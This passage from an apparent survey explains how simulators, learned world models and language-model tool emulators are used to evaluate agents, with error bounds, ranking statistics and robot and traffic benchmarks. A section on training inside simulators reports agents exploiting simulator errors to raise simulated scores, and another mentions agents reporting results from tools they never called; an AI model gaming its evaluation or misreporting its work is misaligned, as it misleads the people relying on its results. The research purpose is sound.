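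A run can also recover from an error. In robotics, a simulated joint angle is nearly always slightly wrong, so the size of an error matters more than its presence. Suppose each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$, a Lipschitz constant. After $t$ steps the error is at most $\varepsilon(1+L+\dots+L^{t-1})$. With $L = 0.9$ it never exceeds $10\varepsilon$. After 50 steps it can reach $50\varepsilon$ with $L = 1$ and about $1{,}160\varepsilon$ with $L = 1.1$. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) finds that when $L = 1$, the error in the total score grows with the square of the number of steps, as in the simulation lemma. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and Goldblum (2026) therefore recommend learned models with low constants. They also show that noise in the rewards does less harm to training if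 it averages zero, because it makes policy updates more variable without biasing them.

The lemma is hard to apply in practice because nobody can measure $\delta$, the largest error over all situations and actions. An evaluator can measure only an average error on runs recorded from an earlier agent. A simulator that errs on 1% of the old refund agent's steps may err on a much larger share of the new agent's. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma for this case, with an extra term for how far the tested policy differs from the one that collected the data.

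### Errors that change no score

The simulation lemma counts every wrong transition, even those that don't affect the result. If the simulated shop gets the colour of every pet bed wrong, $\delta$ can be as high as 1 while the rate of wrongful refunds is exactly right.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a definition. It uses the Bellman operator, which works out what a state is worth from the next reward and the worth of the state that follows:

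$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb E\big[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\big].$$

Here $A$ is the action that policy $\pi$ takes in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, $S'$ is the next state, and $v$ is a function that assigns a value to each state. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if its operator produces the same results as the environment's operator for all of them. The model may be wrong about anything else. As the evaluator adds policies and functions, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect model is left.

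*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) weakened the requirement so that a model only has to give the correct value of each state under each policy in the set. Many imperfect models can do this even when the set contains every possible policy, because a model can be wrong about features that never affect the reward, such as the background of an image. An evaluator with a fixed list of agents needs even less, only the right score from the states where conversations begin.

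Dann, Mansour and Mohri's *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator that left out the static would do badly on any measure that compares full recordings, but it would still score every policy correctly. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which the model gets a transition as wrong as possible and the value of every policy is still exact.

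The guarantee covers only the policies in the set. If the evaluator leaves out a policy, a qualifying model can evaluate it wrongly, and Grimm and colleagues point out that this might be the only optimal policy. A simulator that scores all of last year's refund agents correctly could therefore score a new agent wrongly if it offers partial refunds, which none of the old ones did. The guarantee also depends on what the test counts. If the retailer starts counting an exchange for the wrong colour as a failure, for example, the colour of the pet beds becomes relevant.

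### When a ranking survives

Suppose the retailer compares several agents, and no simulated success rate is off by more than $e$. For any two of them, the worst case is that the first agent's rate is $e$ too high and the second's is $e$ too low, so

$$p_1-p_2 \ge (q_1-q_2)-2e.$$

If two agents' simulated scores differ by more than $2e$, the agent with the higher score is therefore also better in reality. For example, if $e$ is 5 points, an agent that scores 82% in simulation is truly at least 2 points better than one that scores 70%, but it may not be better than one that scores 74%. For the same reason, the agent with the highest simulated score is at most $2e$ worse than the best one on the list.

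If $e$ is 39.5 points, the worst case in the 50-step example, the rule requires a gap of more than 79 points. For the rule to be useful in practice, an evaluator needs a much smaller $e$, and has to get it from real trials.

The rule is also pessimistic, because it assumes that the two errors have opposite signs. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, worked out when two policies share enough of the error for it to cancel. For policies $\pi$ and $\mu$, the real difference in score minus the simulated difference equals

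$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\big[b^\pi\big]-\mathbb E_{d^\mu}\big[b^\mu\big]\Big).$$

The symbol $b$ stands for the model's error at a single step, measured by its effect on the score, and $d$ describes how often a policy reaches each situation. The ranking error is zero if the model's average error over the situations a policy reaches is the same for both policies. A constant error therefore always cancels, while an error that depends on the situation generally cancels only to the extent that the policies reach similar situations. For this reason, Ariq and Ahmad predicted that checkpoints, the versions saved during a single training run, would be easiest to rank with a model.

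One experiment compared 45 policies in each of two simulated movement tasks, cheetah-run and walker-walk. A physics simulator stood in for reality, and the proxy was a world model trained on 500,000 recorded transitions. The world model put about 2% of policy pairs in the wrong order on cheetah-run and about 10% on walker-walk (Kendall correlations of 0.962 and 0.800). Its scores were less accurate than its rankings. The best walker-walk policy scored 171.0 in the physics simulator, but no policy scored above 136.5 in the world model.

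The prediction about checkpoints held on walker-walk, where the model ranked 4.4% of pairs from the same run in the wrong order, compared with 19.1% of pairs from runs with different random seeds. It did not hold on cheetah-run, where errors cancelled slightly less within a run than between runs. Checkpoints with similar training may therefore share a bias, but this still needs to be checked.

Any error in a simulator can change the ranking of options that perform almost equally well. In another example from *Dual-Frontier*, one action reaches the goal half the time and a second action slightly less often, and an arbitrarily small error in the model reverses their order. Choosing the worse action then lowers the success rate only slightly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that reversals of some size are unavoidable when the policies being compared form a continuous range.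 The only exceptions are models that order all the policies correctly, and cases where every policy scores the same in the model or in reality. For a finite list of policies there may be no reversal, but the paper identifies no general condition that guarantees this.

The same paper then asks how long a run can be before a large reversal becomes possible. It counts a reversal as large if reality favours one policy by more than $\eta$ and the model favours the other by more than $\eta$. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, none can occur while the effective horizon is at most

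$$H^*(\eta,\delta)=\frac{(1+\eta)+\sqrt{(1-\eta)^2+4\eta/\delta}}{2}.$$

For a 1% transition error and a tolerance of one point, this gives a horizon of 11 steps. At that horizon, Lobel and Parr's formula limits the error in each score to exactly one point, which agrees with the $2e$ rule.

### The estimated effect of a change

A retailer may want to know how much money a new version of the agent would save per conversation. Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, gives a bound for estimates of this kind. He simulates each person twice, once under each condition, and averages the difference. The estimated average effect then satisfies

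$$\big|\widehat{\text{effect}}-\text{effect}\big| \le 2\varepsilon(b-a).$$

The outcome must lie between $a$ and $b$. $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between the simulated and real shares of outcomes at or below any given value. This limit must hold under both conditions and for every group of similar people.

Suppose wrongful refunds cost between 0 and 200 dollars per conversation and $\varepsilon$ is 0.03. The bound is then 12 dollars. A simulated saving of 15 dollars would imply a real saving of at least 3 dollars, but a simulated saving of 5 dollars would not show whether there is any real saving. For an outcome that is either success or failure, $b-a$ is 1 and the bound reduces to the $2e$ rule.

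Laudy's printed proof wrongly assumes that a small $\varepsilon$ keeps every quantile of the two distributions close together. If half of the conversations cost nothing and half cost 200 dollars, shifting 1% of the probability moves some quantiles by the full 200 dollars. The bound on the average is still correct. If $F$ and $\hat F$ are the real and simulated shares of outcomes at or below $y$, the two averages differ by $\int_a^b (F-\hat F)\,dy$, which is at most $\varepsilon(b-a)$ in size for each condition. Laudy gives the same bound for effects on quantiles, but it does not hold there.

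The assumption about the new version is the hardest to defend, because the retailer can measure $\varepsilon$ for the old agent, which has real customers, but not for an agent that nobody has used yet. Laudy adds a penalty for this extrapolation and expects it to be small when the two conditions are variants of the same thing. Even where $\varepsilon$ can be measured, doing so takes a lot of data. By his formula, detecting a distance of 0.05 with 80% power takes 968 real observations under each condition.

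The bound also covers only the average. In one of Laudy's examples, two simulators exactly reproduce the real outcomes under both conditions and agree on the average effect, but 87% of people benefit from the change in one simulator and only 61% in the other. Real data can't show which is right, because nobody experiences both conditions at once.

### Picking the winner

Choosing the version with the highest simulated score introduces another error, because that score is likely to be too high. Suppose the retailer has ten equally good versions of the agent, and the simulator's error for each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of the ten errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is about 7.7 points too high. With 100 versions, it is about 12.5 points too high. If Nubank's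 29 configurations had been equally good, with errors of this kind, the winner would have looked about 10 points better than it was.

Choosing the version with the highest simulated score tends to overstate how good that version is, an effect decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Running more simulated conversations doesn't remove it, because the errors are biases of the simulator. A bias shared by all the versions doesn't add to the effect, so if three quarters of the error variance is common to all ten versions, selection inflates the winner's score by only 3.8 points.

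Choosing the version with the highest simulated score still helps when the versions really differ. If their true success rates also have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's simulated score will be on average 10.9 points above the mean of the ten. About half of that lead will be real, so the retailer can expect to gain 5.4 points rather than 10.9.

Ariq and Ahmad tested for the curse by drawing random pools of 8 to 32 policies from their 45 and picking the policy in each pool that scored highest in the world model. On walker-walk, the average gap between the chosen policy and the truly best one in its pool rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale as the pools grew. On cheetah-run, where the world model ranked the policies almost perfectly, the gap fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001. The pools overlapped and shared one world model per task, so these results can't show how common the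 problem is.

### Training inside the simulator

When a developer trains an agent in a simulator, each update reinforces whatever behaviour raises the simulated score, even if it does so only because of a mistake in the simulator. If simulated customers drop any demand once the agent repeats a sentence three times, the agent will learn to repeat itself. Researchers call this model exploitation. Unlike picking the best of ten candidates, training can produce behaviour that no candidate showed at the start.

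Developers usually train a world model to minimise its average error on recorded data. Dann and colleagues object that a model with 99% average accuracy can still fail on one crucial transition, which an optimised policy can then visit again and again. They propose to train the model against an opponent that searches for the policy whose real and simulated scores differ most:

$$\min_{\hat M}\max_{\pi}\big|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\big|.$$

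$M$ is the real environment and $\hat M$ is the model. In their control experiments, this reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that affect the score.

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a policy that learned to exploit errors in its simulator, a learned world model of a team-based video game. The policy trained only in that model and came to win a third of its real games when playing on one of the two sides. Further training then cut its real win rate to almost zero within a few updates, while its results in the world model kept improving. The policy was learning to stop fighting, and its kills and deaths in real games fell along with its wins (correlations of 0.84 and 0.82). No quantity tracked during training, such as simulated reward or simulated deaths, had a correlation with real wins above 0.37 in absolute value. The remedy was to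 keep retraining the world model on the policy's newest real games and to hold the policy close to the version that had done best in real games.

Training a policy against a simulator can lower its real score without raising its simulated one. Ariq and Ahmad gave ten policies per task 500 further training updates against a fixed world model. Real scores fell by an average of 22.4 points on cheetah-run and 28.5 on walker-walk, while scores in the model fell by only 4.6 and 17.5. One cheetah policy fell from 328.8 to 150.0 in the real environment while its score in the model moved from 371.6 to 372.9, so an evaluator who watched only for suspiciously good results would have missed the decline.

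In practice, AI systems do not always exploit a simulator's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a method that plans a short way ahead in a learned model, takes one action, observes the real result and plans again. On a task that requires swinging a two-part pendulum upright, the predicted and actual scores differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to errors having little time to build up before the next real observation. That explanation fits the simulation lemma, though a single task is weak evidence.

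Training an agent in the simulator also affects the $2e$ rule. Lobel and Parr use the same reasoning to show that, in reality, the simulator's best policy scores at most $2e$ below the best possible policy, where $e$ is the maximum score error. That maximum has to include the error for the optimised policy. If the retailer measures $e$ on ordinary agents and then trains a new one in the simulator, the old value no longer applies, and the retailer has to run real trials with the new agent.

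## Simulators and learned world models for robots and vehicles

Real trials take an especially large amount of human work for robots, because people have to supervise the machine and reset the scene after each attempt. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 runs took 100 hours of human work. Roboticists have long used physics simulators for some of these trials. More recently they have also tried learned world models that generate video, and have checked how well the results agree with those from real robots.

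### One test run, step by step

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, test policies for a robot arm that follows written instructions. One run goes like this:

1. The evaluator takes the first image of a real run, which combines the views of two fixed cameras and a third on the arm's wrist.
2. The policy receives the image, the instruction and the positions of the arm's joints, and returns a short series of movements.
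3. The world model receives the recent images and these movements, and generates the next images.
4. The policy receives the newest generated image and chooses its next movements. The exchange continues for 30 seconds of video.
5. A judge looks at the video and scores it. The judge can be a person or a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images.

With $\ell$ for the instruction, $s_t$ for the joint positions and $\hat o_t$ for the generated image, each round consists of

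$$a_t=\pi(\hat o_t,s_t,\ell),\qquad \hat o_{t+1}\sim M(\,\cdot\mid \hat o_{\le t},a_t).$$

In a closed-loop test, the policy chooses an action based on a real first image, the world model generates the next image in response, and the cycle repeats using only generated images. In an open-loop test, the world model instead receives the actions from a recording, and evaluators compare its video with the recorded one. This test is easier because no policy has to react to the model's mistakes.

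Jeon and colleagues give the instruction only to the policy, because a video world model that also received it might generate a success whatever the arm did. They calculate the joint positions from the policy's commands, which keeps the policy's inputs consistent with the movements that the world model receives. A weakness of this method seems to be that the calculated positions can continue past a table that would stop a real arm.

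The judge is GPT-4o, which receives one frame per second and gives a score from 0 to 5. Completing the task earns 5, and approaching the right object earns 2. If the world model breaks down just as the arm touches the object, for instance because the object disappears, the policy still earns 3. A pass-or-fail score would count the simulator's error as a failure of the policy.

Some judges are given much less of each run. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the released code of WorldGym, an earlier system of this kind, gives the judge only frames 0, 20 and 40. An arm that knocks something over and rights it between two of those frames would get a perfect score.

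### Physics engines and video models

A physics simulator keeps a list of all objects with their shapes, masses and positions. At each small time step, it calculates the forces, moves the objects and draws the picture the robot's camera would take. SIMPLER, the set of scenes that Li, Hsu and colleagues built, uses this kind of simulator. A simple rule can score the robot, such as checking whether a carrot is on a plate, because the simulator records both positions.

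With a physics simulator, the main work is building each scene. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) add in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that some things, such as how soft objects deform, are hard to code at all. A physics simulator's errors also tend to repeat. If its builders set the friction too low, it is too low in every run. Similarly, a policy trained on photographs may do badly with rendered images, however good its movements are.

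A video model learns from recordings and keeps no list of objects. Quevedo and colleagues argue that one such model could serve for any policy and any task, since they all share the same physical world. To test a policy in a new kitchen, an evaluator needs one photograph of it. The runs are also cheap once the model is trained. Jeon and colleagues' 4,186 runs took 100 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors. At the rate Ma and colleagues cite, the same number of physical runs would take about 167 hours of human work.

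Learned video models make different errors from physics engines. Quevedo and colleagues found that their model reproduced a robot arm's movements very well but was poor at simulating what happens when the arm touches something, which usually determines whether a task succeeds. Objects in a video model can also vanish or turn into other objects, which cannot happen in a physics engine.

### How far the scores agree with real robots

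Quevedo and colleagues first compared their model with LIBERO, a hand-built simulator. The model ranked the policies correctly, but it underrated actions like those in its training data and overrated unfamiliar ones. Such a bias can reverse a ranking. Suppose a policy that uses familiar actions truly succeeds 60% of the time but scores 56% in the model, while one that uses unfamiliar actions succeeds 52% of the time but scores 60%. An evaluator relying on the model would choose the second policy, even though it is worse.

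The later version, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues' *WorldGym*, made the comparison with real robots, using three policies on 17 tasks with ten starting images per task. A third-party summary gives a correlation of 0.78 between real and generated results over the 51 combinations of policy and task. The same summary lists success rates of 70.6% in real runs and 67.4% in generated ones for OpenVLA, 20.0% and 23.8% for Octo, and 18.5% and 15.5% for RT-1-X.

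These averages are close, and the order is right. But OpenVLA was so far ahead that even a poor simulator would probably have put it first. The other two differ by 1.5 points in the real trials, with a standard error of about 4.3 points if each made 170 runs, so those trials do not show which is better. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* repeats the test with five world models and calculates the correlation for each policy separately as well as over all 51 pairs. The per-policy correlations are a stricter test, because a large gap between policies cannot raise them.

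Jeon and colleagues report the highest agreement. They compared the results of eight policies with the same policies' results in RoboArena, a benchmark for which several laboratories run the same policies on real robot arms. The Pearson correlation was 0.989. The Spearman correlation was 0.970, the value expected if the two rankings differed only by one tied pair and one swap of neighbouring policies.

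Eight policies are few, however. To see how much chance could matter, one can transform the correlation into $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N-3}$ for $N$ policies. For $r=0.989$ and $N=8$, $z$ is 2.60 with a standard error of 0.45. Converting the ends of the 95% interval back gives a range from 0.94 to 0.998. The same calculation for the other results over eight policies gives wider intervals:

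| Test | What the judge scores | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues, GPT-4o as judge | Progress, 0 to 5 | 0.989 | 0.94 to 0.998 |
| The same, Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Progress, 0 to 5 | 0.944 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| The same, GPT-4o as judge | Success or failure | 0.901 | 0.54 to 0.98 |
| Runway, human graders | Progress | 0.95 | 0.74 to 0.99 |

The last row comes from Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, which tests the company's own world model. Human graders gave more than 16,000 ratings to 1,450 simulated runs. These ratings make each policy's score more precise, but the test still covers only eight policies. Runway also took its cases from RoboArena, so the result provides little evidence about other robots.

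The correlation is strong even at the low end of Jeon and colleagues' first interval. The next two rows show how much it depends on the judge and the scoring. Letting the judge use the wrist camera to decide on success lowered the Spearman correlation from 0.970 to 0.862, because that view contains the most errors. An evaluator building a similar test for another robot would have to choose the judge and the scoring without knowing the real ranking.

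Jeon and colleagues then edited real images so that the arm seemed to stand in a spacecraft, a mine or an operating room. The policies' scores in these settings correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena results. They present this as a sign that researchers can evaluate policies in places too dangerous for trials. But nobody ran the arm in a real mine, and the result would look the same if the world model ignored the new surroundings and kept simulating a laboratory.

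The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that all such agreement depends on which policies are tested. The eight policies in RoboArena were not trained inside RoboWorld, where they might have learned to exploit the model's errors.

### What makes a video model a good evaluator

A video model usually trains on real past images, but in a test it has to continue from its own flawed images. Jeon and colleagues tried to fix this mismatch by training a model on images it had generated, using a small data set of a robot pushing objects. The resulting videos looked plausible but followed the robot's actions less well. Each action was recorded in a real scene, so when the generated scene drifts away from that scene, the model learns a false connection between the action and its result.

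Their own method is a compromise that gives the model a mix of images it has partly denoised itself and noisy versions of real ones. For the wrist camera, the statistical distance between generated and real videos (lower is better) was 231 with the full method, 258.5 without the model's own images and 294 without the real ones.

Ma and colleagues studied the question on a larger scale with WMBench, a benchmark of 2,989 recorded runs of eight tasks. About half the runs come from human operators and half from policies, including failed attempts. More than 100 teams submitted world models to a public contest based on the benchmark. Ma and colleagues chained 324,000 short segments from the submissions into roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete runs of about 20 to 30 segments each. Three people scored every run from 0 to 3.

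They conclude that a good evaluator mainly has to stay faithful to the robot's actions over long runs, and that realism over short stretches matters less. But the correlations they report suggest otherwise. Across the submitted models, the human score correlated on average at 0.78 with measures of visual fidelity, 0.71 with those of geometry and 0.59 with those of meaning. The best single predictor, at 0.88, was whether objects kept their appearance from frame to frame.

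Part of the explanation lies in the score itself. A run gets 3 points if the outcome matches reality and the video looks right, 2 if only the outcome matches, 1 if only the video looks right, and 0 if neither does. The average score of a world model is therefore

$$2\,P(\text{right outcome})+P(\text{good video}).$$

Suppose model A predicts the right outcome in 60% of runs but its video always looks bad, while model B is right in only 50% but its video always looks good. Model A is the better evaluator, yet it scores 1.2 and model B scores 2.0. Because the score rewards visual quality, any measure of visual quality will correlate with it, so the correlation of 0.78 does not show that good-looking video leads to correct policy evaluations.

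The negative correlations are more informative. Background stability correlated at −0.45 with the human score, and pixel stability at −0.42. Ma and colleagues explain that a model can do very well on both by generating a still picture, which ignores every action. Both measures already penalize video with little motion, but the penalty was evidently too weak. A language model's rating of the physics of each interaction was also a poor guide to the human score, with a correlation of −0.11.

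In a separate experiment on long runs, Ma and colleagues had six models generate 40 seconds of video and compared each eight-second stretch with the recording. In the first stretch, Stable Video Diffusion, an older model, had the most realistic single frames of the five general-purpose models. Its distance from real frames was 143, against 216 to 258 for the others. In the second stretch its distance rose to 381, the worst of all, so an evaluator who had looked only at the start would have picked the model that failed first. Adding a memory of the first frame and of earlier motion to another model, Wan 2.1, reduced its distance in the last stretch from 317 to 122.

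To test faithfulness to actions, the experiments varied how the robot's movements enter the video model and measured how closely the generated arm followed the recorded path (higher is better). Accuracy was 0.158 without any information about the movements and only 0.162 when the model received them through cross-attention, a common way of feeding text into a video model. It rose to 0.353 when the model instead received a picture of the planned gripper position, aligned with the image it had to generate. These results show how to build a model that follows actions, but the experiments did not compare the policy rankings that each version would produce.

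One of their recommendations, to add general videos of physical events to the robot data, looks doubtful. They report that this gave the best overall result, an average of 0.614 over seven measures. But most of the gain came from pixel stability, which correlated at −0.42 with the human score. The average of the other six measures fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612.

A model can also serve as the judge for WMBench. Ma and colleagues trained one that matched the human score exactly on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos and came within one level on 99.2%. But a judge can be within one level and still be wrong about whether the simulated run agreed with reality, because the step from 1 to 2 separates wrong outcomes from right ones.

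### Failures behind a correct success rate

A developer who wants to improve a policy needs to know how it fails. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven world models could show this. They ran the same policies from the same starting scenes in each world model and in a reference environment. The largest part of the test used RoboTwin, a physics simulator of a two-armed robot, with 20 tasks, five policies and 50 runs of each policy on each task. They also used LIBERO and a real humanoid robot, the G1.

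For every failed run, two experts recorded the kind of failure and the stage at which it happened. In a planning failure, the robot goes for the wrong object or does things in the wrong order. In an execution failure, it tries the right thing but fails, for instance by dropping a cloth. The experts agreed on 92% of cases, and a third person settled the rest.

Zhang and colleagues also compared RoboTwin with itself by repeating the reference runs from the same scenes. This shows how large the differences would be even with a perfect simulator, which makes their results much easier to interpret.

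On average, the world models' rates of planning and execution failures were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 6.1 points for the repeated runs. The rates are shares of all runs, so a model that shows too many failures does badly on this measure even if its mix of planning and execution failures is right. For example, if 20% of reference runs end in planning failures and 20% in execution failures, a model that shows 40% of each is off by 20 points.

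The correlations across policies do not have this problem, and they are worse. Zhang and colleagues calculated them within each task and then averaged over tasks:

| | Success rate | Stage of failure |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin repeated | 0.942 | 0.903 |
| DW05, the best world model for success rate | 0.597 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| DreamDojo, the worst for success rate | −0.307 | −0.123 |

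DreamDojo tended to rank the policies in reverse order. DW05 was moderately good for predicting which policy succeeds more often, but almost useless for predicting where each one fails. In a task where the robot has to arrange blocks by size, a policy called FastWAM failed to grasp the small block in 66% of reference runs and failed to place a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, the shares were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo's generated video would have worked on placing when the main problem was grasping.

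The success-rate correlations are also far below RoboWorld's 0.989. Chance cannot explain the gap, since the repeated runs reached 0.942. Part of the reason may be that Jeon and colleagues compared each policy's average over many tasks and rooms, in which errors on single tasks can cancel. Zhang and colleagues required the right order of policies within each task, and three of their five policies differed only in the amount of training data. The world models and robots also differed. A high correlation on a leaderboard is therefore weak support for using a world model to choose between similar policies for one job.

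In the last part of the test, Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized an object in small steps and looked for pairs of neighbouring settings where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 points. They selected 60 such pairs in RoboTwin and remeasured the reference rates with new random seeds, so that lucky runs would not inflate the difference. They tested whether each world model could predict which setting was worse, and by how much.

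No model was best at getting the direction right for all three types of change. The best score for each type was 68.5% for position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size, while repeated runs of RoboTwin scored between 95 and 100%. In one case, a policy's success at adjusting a bottle fell from 100% to 0% when the bottle's angle changed from −60 to −80 degrees. Four of the seven models showed an improvement, one showed no change and two showed a drop of 20 points.

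In 400 of 420 comparisons, or 95.2%, the world models underestimated the change. The selection of pairs partly explains this, because it left out every small change that a model might have exaggerated, and no model can exaggerate a fall from 100% to 0. The selection is a weaker explanation for the models' frequent errors about the direction of the change. This part of the test used only a physics simulator as the reference, so it shows that the video models do not reproduce RoboTwin's limits, but not how well RoboTwin reproduces those of a real robot. A developer who wants to know how far an object can move before a policy fails should still use physical trials, or at least a physics simulator.

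### Simulated traffic

A car shares the road with people who react to it. The easiest way to simulate them is to replay a recording, but recorded drivers don't respond to the tested car. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded driver behind may hit it, even though a real driver would have avoided the crash. Engineers therefore use traffic models, policies that control the simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

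To score a traffic model for realism, evaluators can give it the beginning of a recorded scene and have it generate many possible continuations. Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge, a public contest, asks for 32 of them, each eight seconds long. The evaluator then measures features such as speed, distance to the nearest road user, collisions and departures from the road. For each feature, the continuations give a distribution $\hat P$, and the score depends on how probable the recorded values $x_t$ are under it:

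$$\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \hat P(x_t)\Big).$$

The overall score is a weighted average over the features. Using a distribution is sensible because a driver who could have turned left or right did only one, and a model that allows for both should not lose all credit. But it also means a perfect model scores below 1. If 90% of drivers give way to a merging car and 10% do not, a model that predicts exactly these proportions scores about 0.72 on average. The score is therefore useful for comparing models, but its absolute value means little.

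Such a score also barely changes when a model gets rare behaviour wrong. Suppose one driver in 1,000 cuts in dangerously. A traffic model with the correct rate scores 0.992 on this feature, and a model with a rate of one in 10,000 scores 0.991. The second model would look almost as realistic as the first, but the tested car would face only a tenth as many dangerous cut-ins.

Yu and colleagues' distinction between predicting and intervening also applies to traffic models. A new driving system may leave smaller gaps or hesitate more at junctions, and the recording does not show how people would respond to this.

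A complete test also has to supply what the car's cameras would see. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes two approaches. The survey reports that the developers of GAIA-3, a world model for driving, list evaluating driving policies among its uses, but this doesn't show that its results match those on the road. OmniDreams is a hybrid that generates only the sensor images, while a conventional simulator called AlpaSim handles the traffic and physics. This avoids one of the main weaknesses of the robot tests, because AlpaSim tracks every vehicle's position, so a simple rule can detect a collision and no judge has to find it in generated video.

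## Language models standing in for tools and software

AlpaSim stores a record of its simulated traffic, but a simulator for software agents doesn't need one. These agents receive only text from their surroundings, such as database rows, an email server's confirmation, or the output of a shell (a program that runs typed commands). A language model can write such text, so it can stand in for a tool even when nobody has a working copy of the tool.

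In 2023, Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, an early system of this type, to find risky behaviour in agents without connecting them to real tools (*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*). Williams and colleagues also used simulated tool responses when they replayed recorded conversations.

### What the language model receives

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OccuBench*, give the simulating model four things before a test starts. For the refund agent they would be:

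- a prompt with the rules of the shop's software and the errors it can return
- a list of the tools, with the inputs each one takes and an example of its output
- the starting state, such as the orders and their delivery dates
- a note on each part of the state, for instance that the refunded total rises with every refund.

Whenever the agent calls a tool, the model reads the call and the history so far, and writes a reply in JSON, a common format for structured data. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) describes a similar request, which contains the tool's description, its input format, the call and the earlier messages. Hu and colleagues write each step as

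$$(s_{t+1},o_{t+1})=f_\theta(s_t,a_t;c),$$

where $c$ is the material listed above, $a_t$ the call, $o_{t+1}$ the reply and $s_t$ the state. But no file or database holds $s_t$. The model has to work it out again at every call from the starting state and the history. If the agent refunds 40 dollars in its third call and looks up the order in its ninth, the order will show the refund only if the model takes the third call into account.

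Because a new environment requires only text, Hu and colleagues built 382 tasks in 65 specialised fields, including emergency-room triage and customs processing, for which they knew of no public test environment. They also made the tools unreliable by adding a few lines to the prompt. Nine agents completed an average of 67.5% of the tasks when the tools worked, 62.6% when some calls returned visible errors, and 53.4% when some replies left out data without an error message. A retailer could use the same method to test how its agent handles a slow payment system.

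Hu and colleagues concede that such a simulator reproduces the logic of a field but not its data, because the model makes up the values it returns. They recommend also testing in a real environment when amounts must be correct to the cent, which applies to refunds.

### Software that keeps the state itself

An executable sandbox runs real software, such as a database or a shell, in an isolated copy. The invented shop in τ-bench is a simpler version of the same idea. Both keep their state outside any language model, so a second lookup returns the same record as the first unless something has changed it. This also makes scoring easier. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses tools with fixed rules, so a program can recompute the correct reply to every call and detect agents that report results from a tool they never called.

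Many services do not let evaluators copy their software. For *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore imitated tools from personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and Lark, a Chinese office suite, which all require an account. They first wrote valid calls for each tool and ran them on the live service with test accounts. A language model then altered these calls to make invalid ones, with missing fields, out-of-range values or contradictory inputs. The team recorded how the service responded to both kinds of call, and a language model used the records to write a Python program that imitates each tool. The program reads and changes a structured file in which, for example, a user has calendars and each calendar has events.

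They checked the result for Lark with 50 recorded calls, half of which had succeeded on the real service. Before each call, they restored the state from the real call. The imitation succeeded or failed as the real tool had in 47 of the 50 cases (94%, with a 95% interval of about 84 to 98%). A simulator based only on the tools' documentation agreed in 58% of cases and rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls. Documentation often omits how a service treats unusual inputs, and the simulator evidently filled the gaps with restrictions that the real service does not have.

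Lark is only one of the 12 personal services, and the 94% covers single calls from a correct starting state. The method also requires some access to the real service, so it would not have helped Hu and colleagues with fields where they had no access. The retailer should be able to get access easily, since it can call its own refund tool from a test account.

### Correct replies with a wrong state

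A tool call can do two things, return a reply and change stored data. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, scored language models on each separately. They collected 400 calls from 167 small software environments and gave seven models the full state before the call, the call itself and the tool's program code. Each model had to return the reply $\hat o$ and a list of changes $\hat\Delta$. The reply counted as correct if it matched the real one exactly, $\hat o=o$. The state counted as correct if applying the listed changes to the old state $s$ gave the true new state:

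$$\mathrm{Apply}(s,\hat\Delta)=s'.$$

The correct answers came from running the code. The results below are the lowest and highest scores among the seven models, with reasoning mode off.

| Changes to the stored data | Calls | Correct replies | Correct states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 66 to 84% | 99 to 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 10 to 96% | 22 to 50% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 12.5 to 81.5% | 8.5 to 17.5% |
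| 7 to 12 | 50 | 8 to 74% | 4 to 28% |

The very low reply scores come from two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7, which often returned the right message without the JSON around it. Missing JSON does not affect the state scores. Across the 300 calls that changed the state, the models got the state right in 10 to 23% of cases. The best model, Qwen3.5, improved only to 24.7% when it could reason first.

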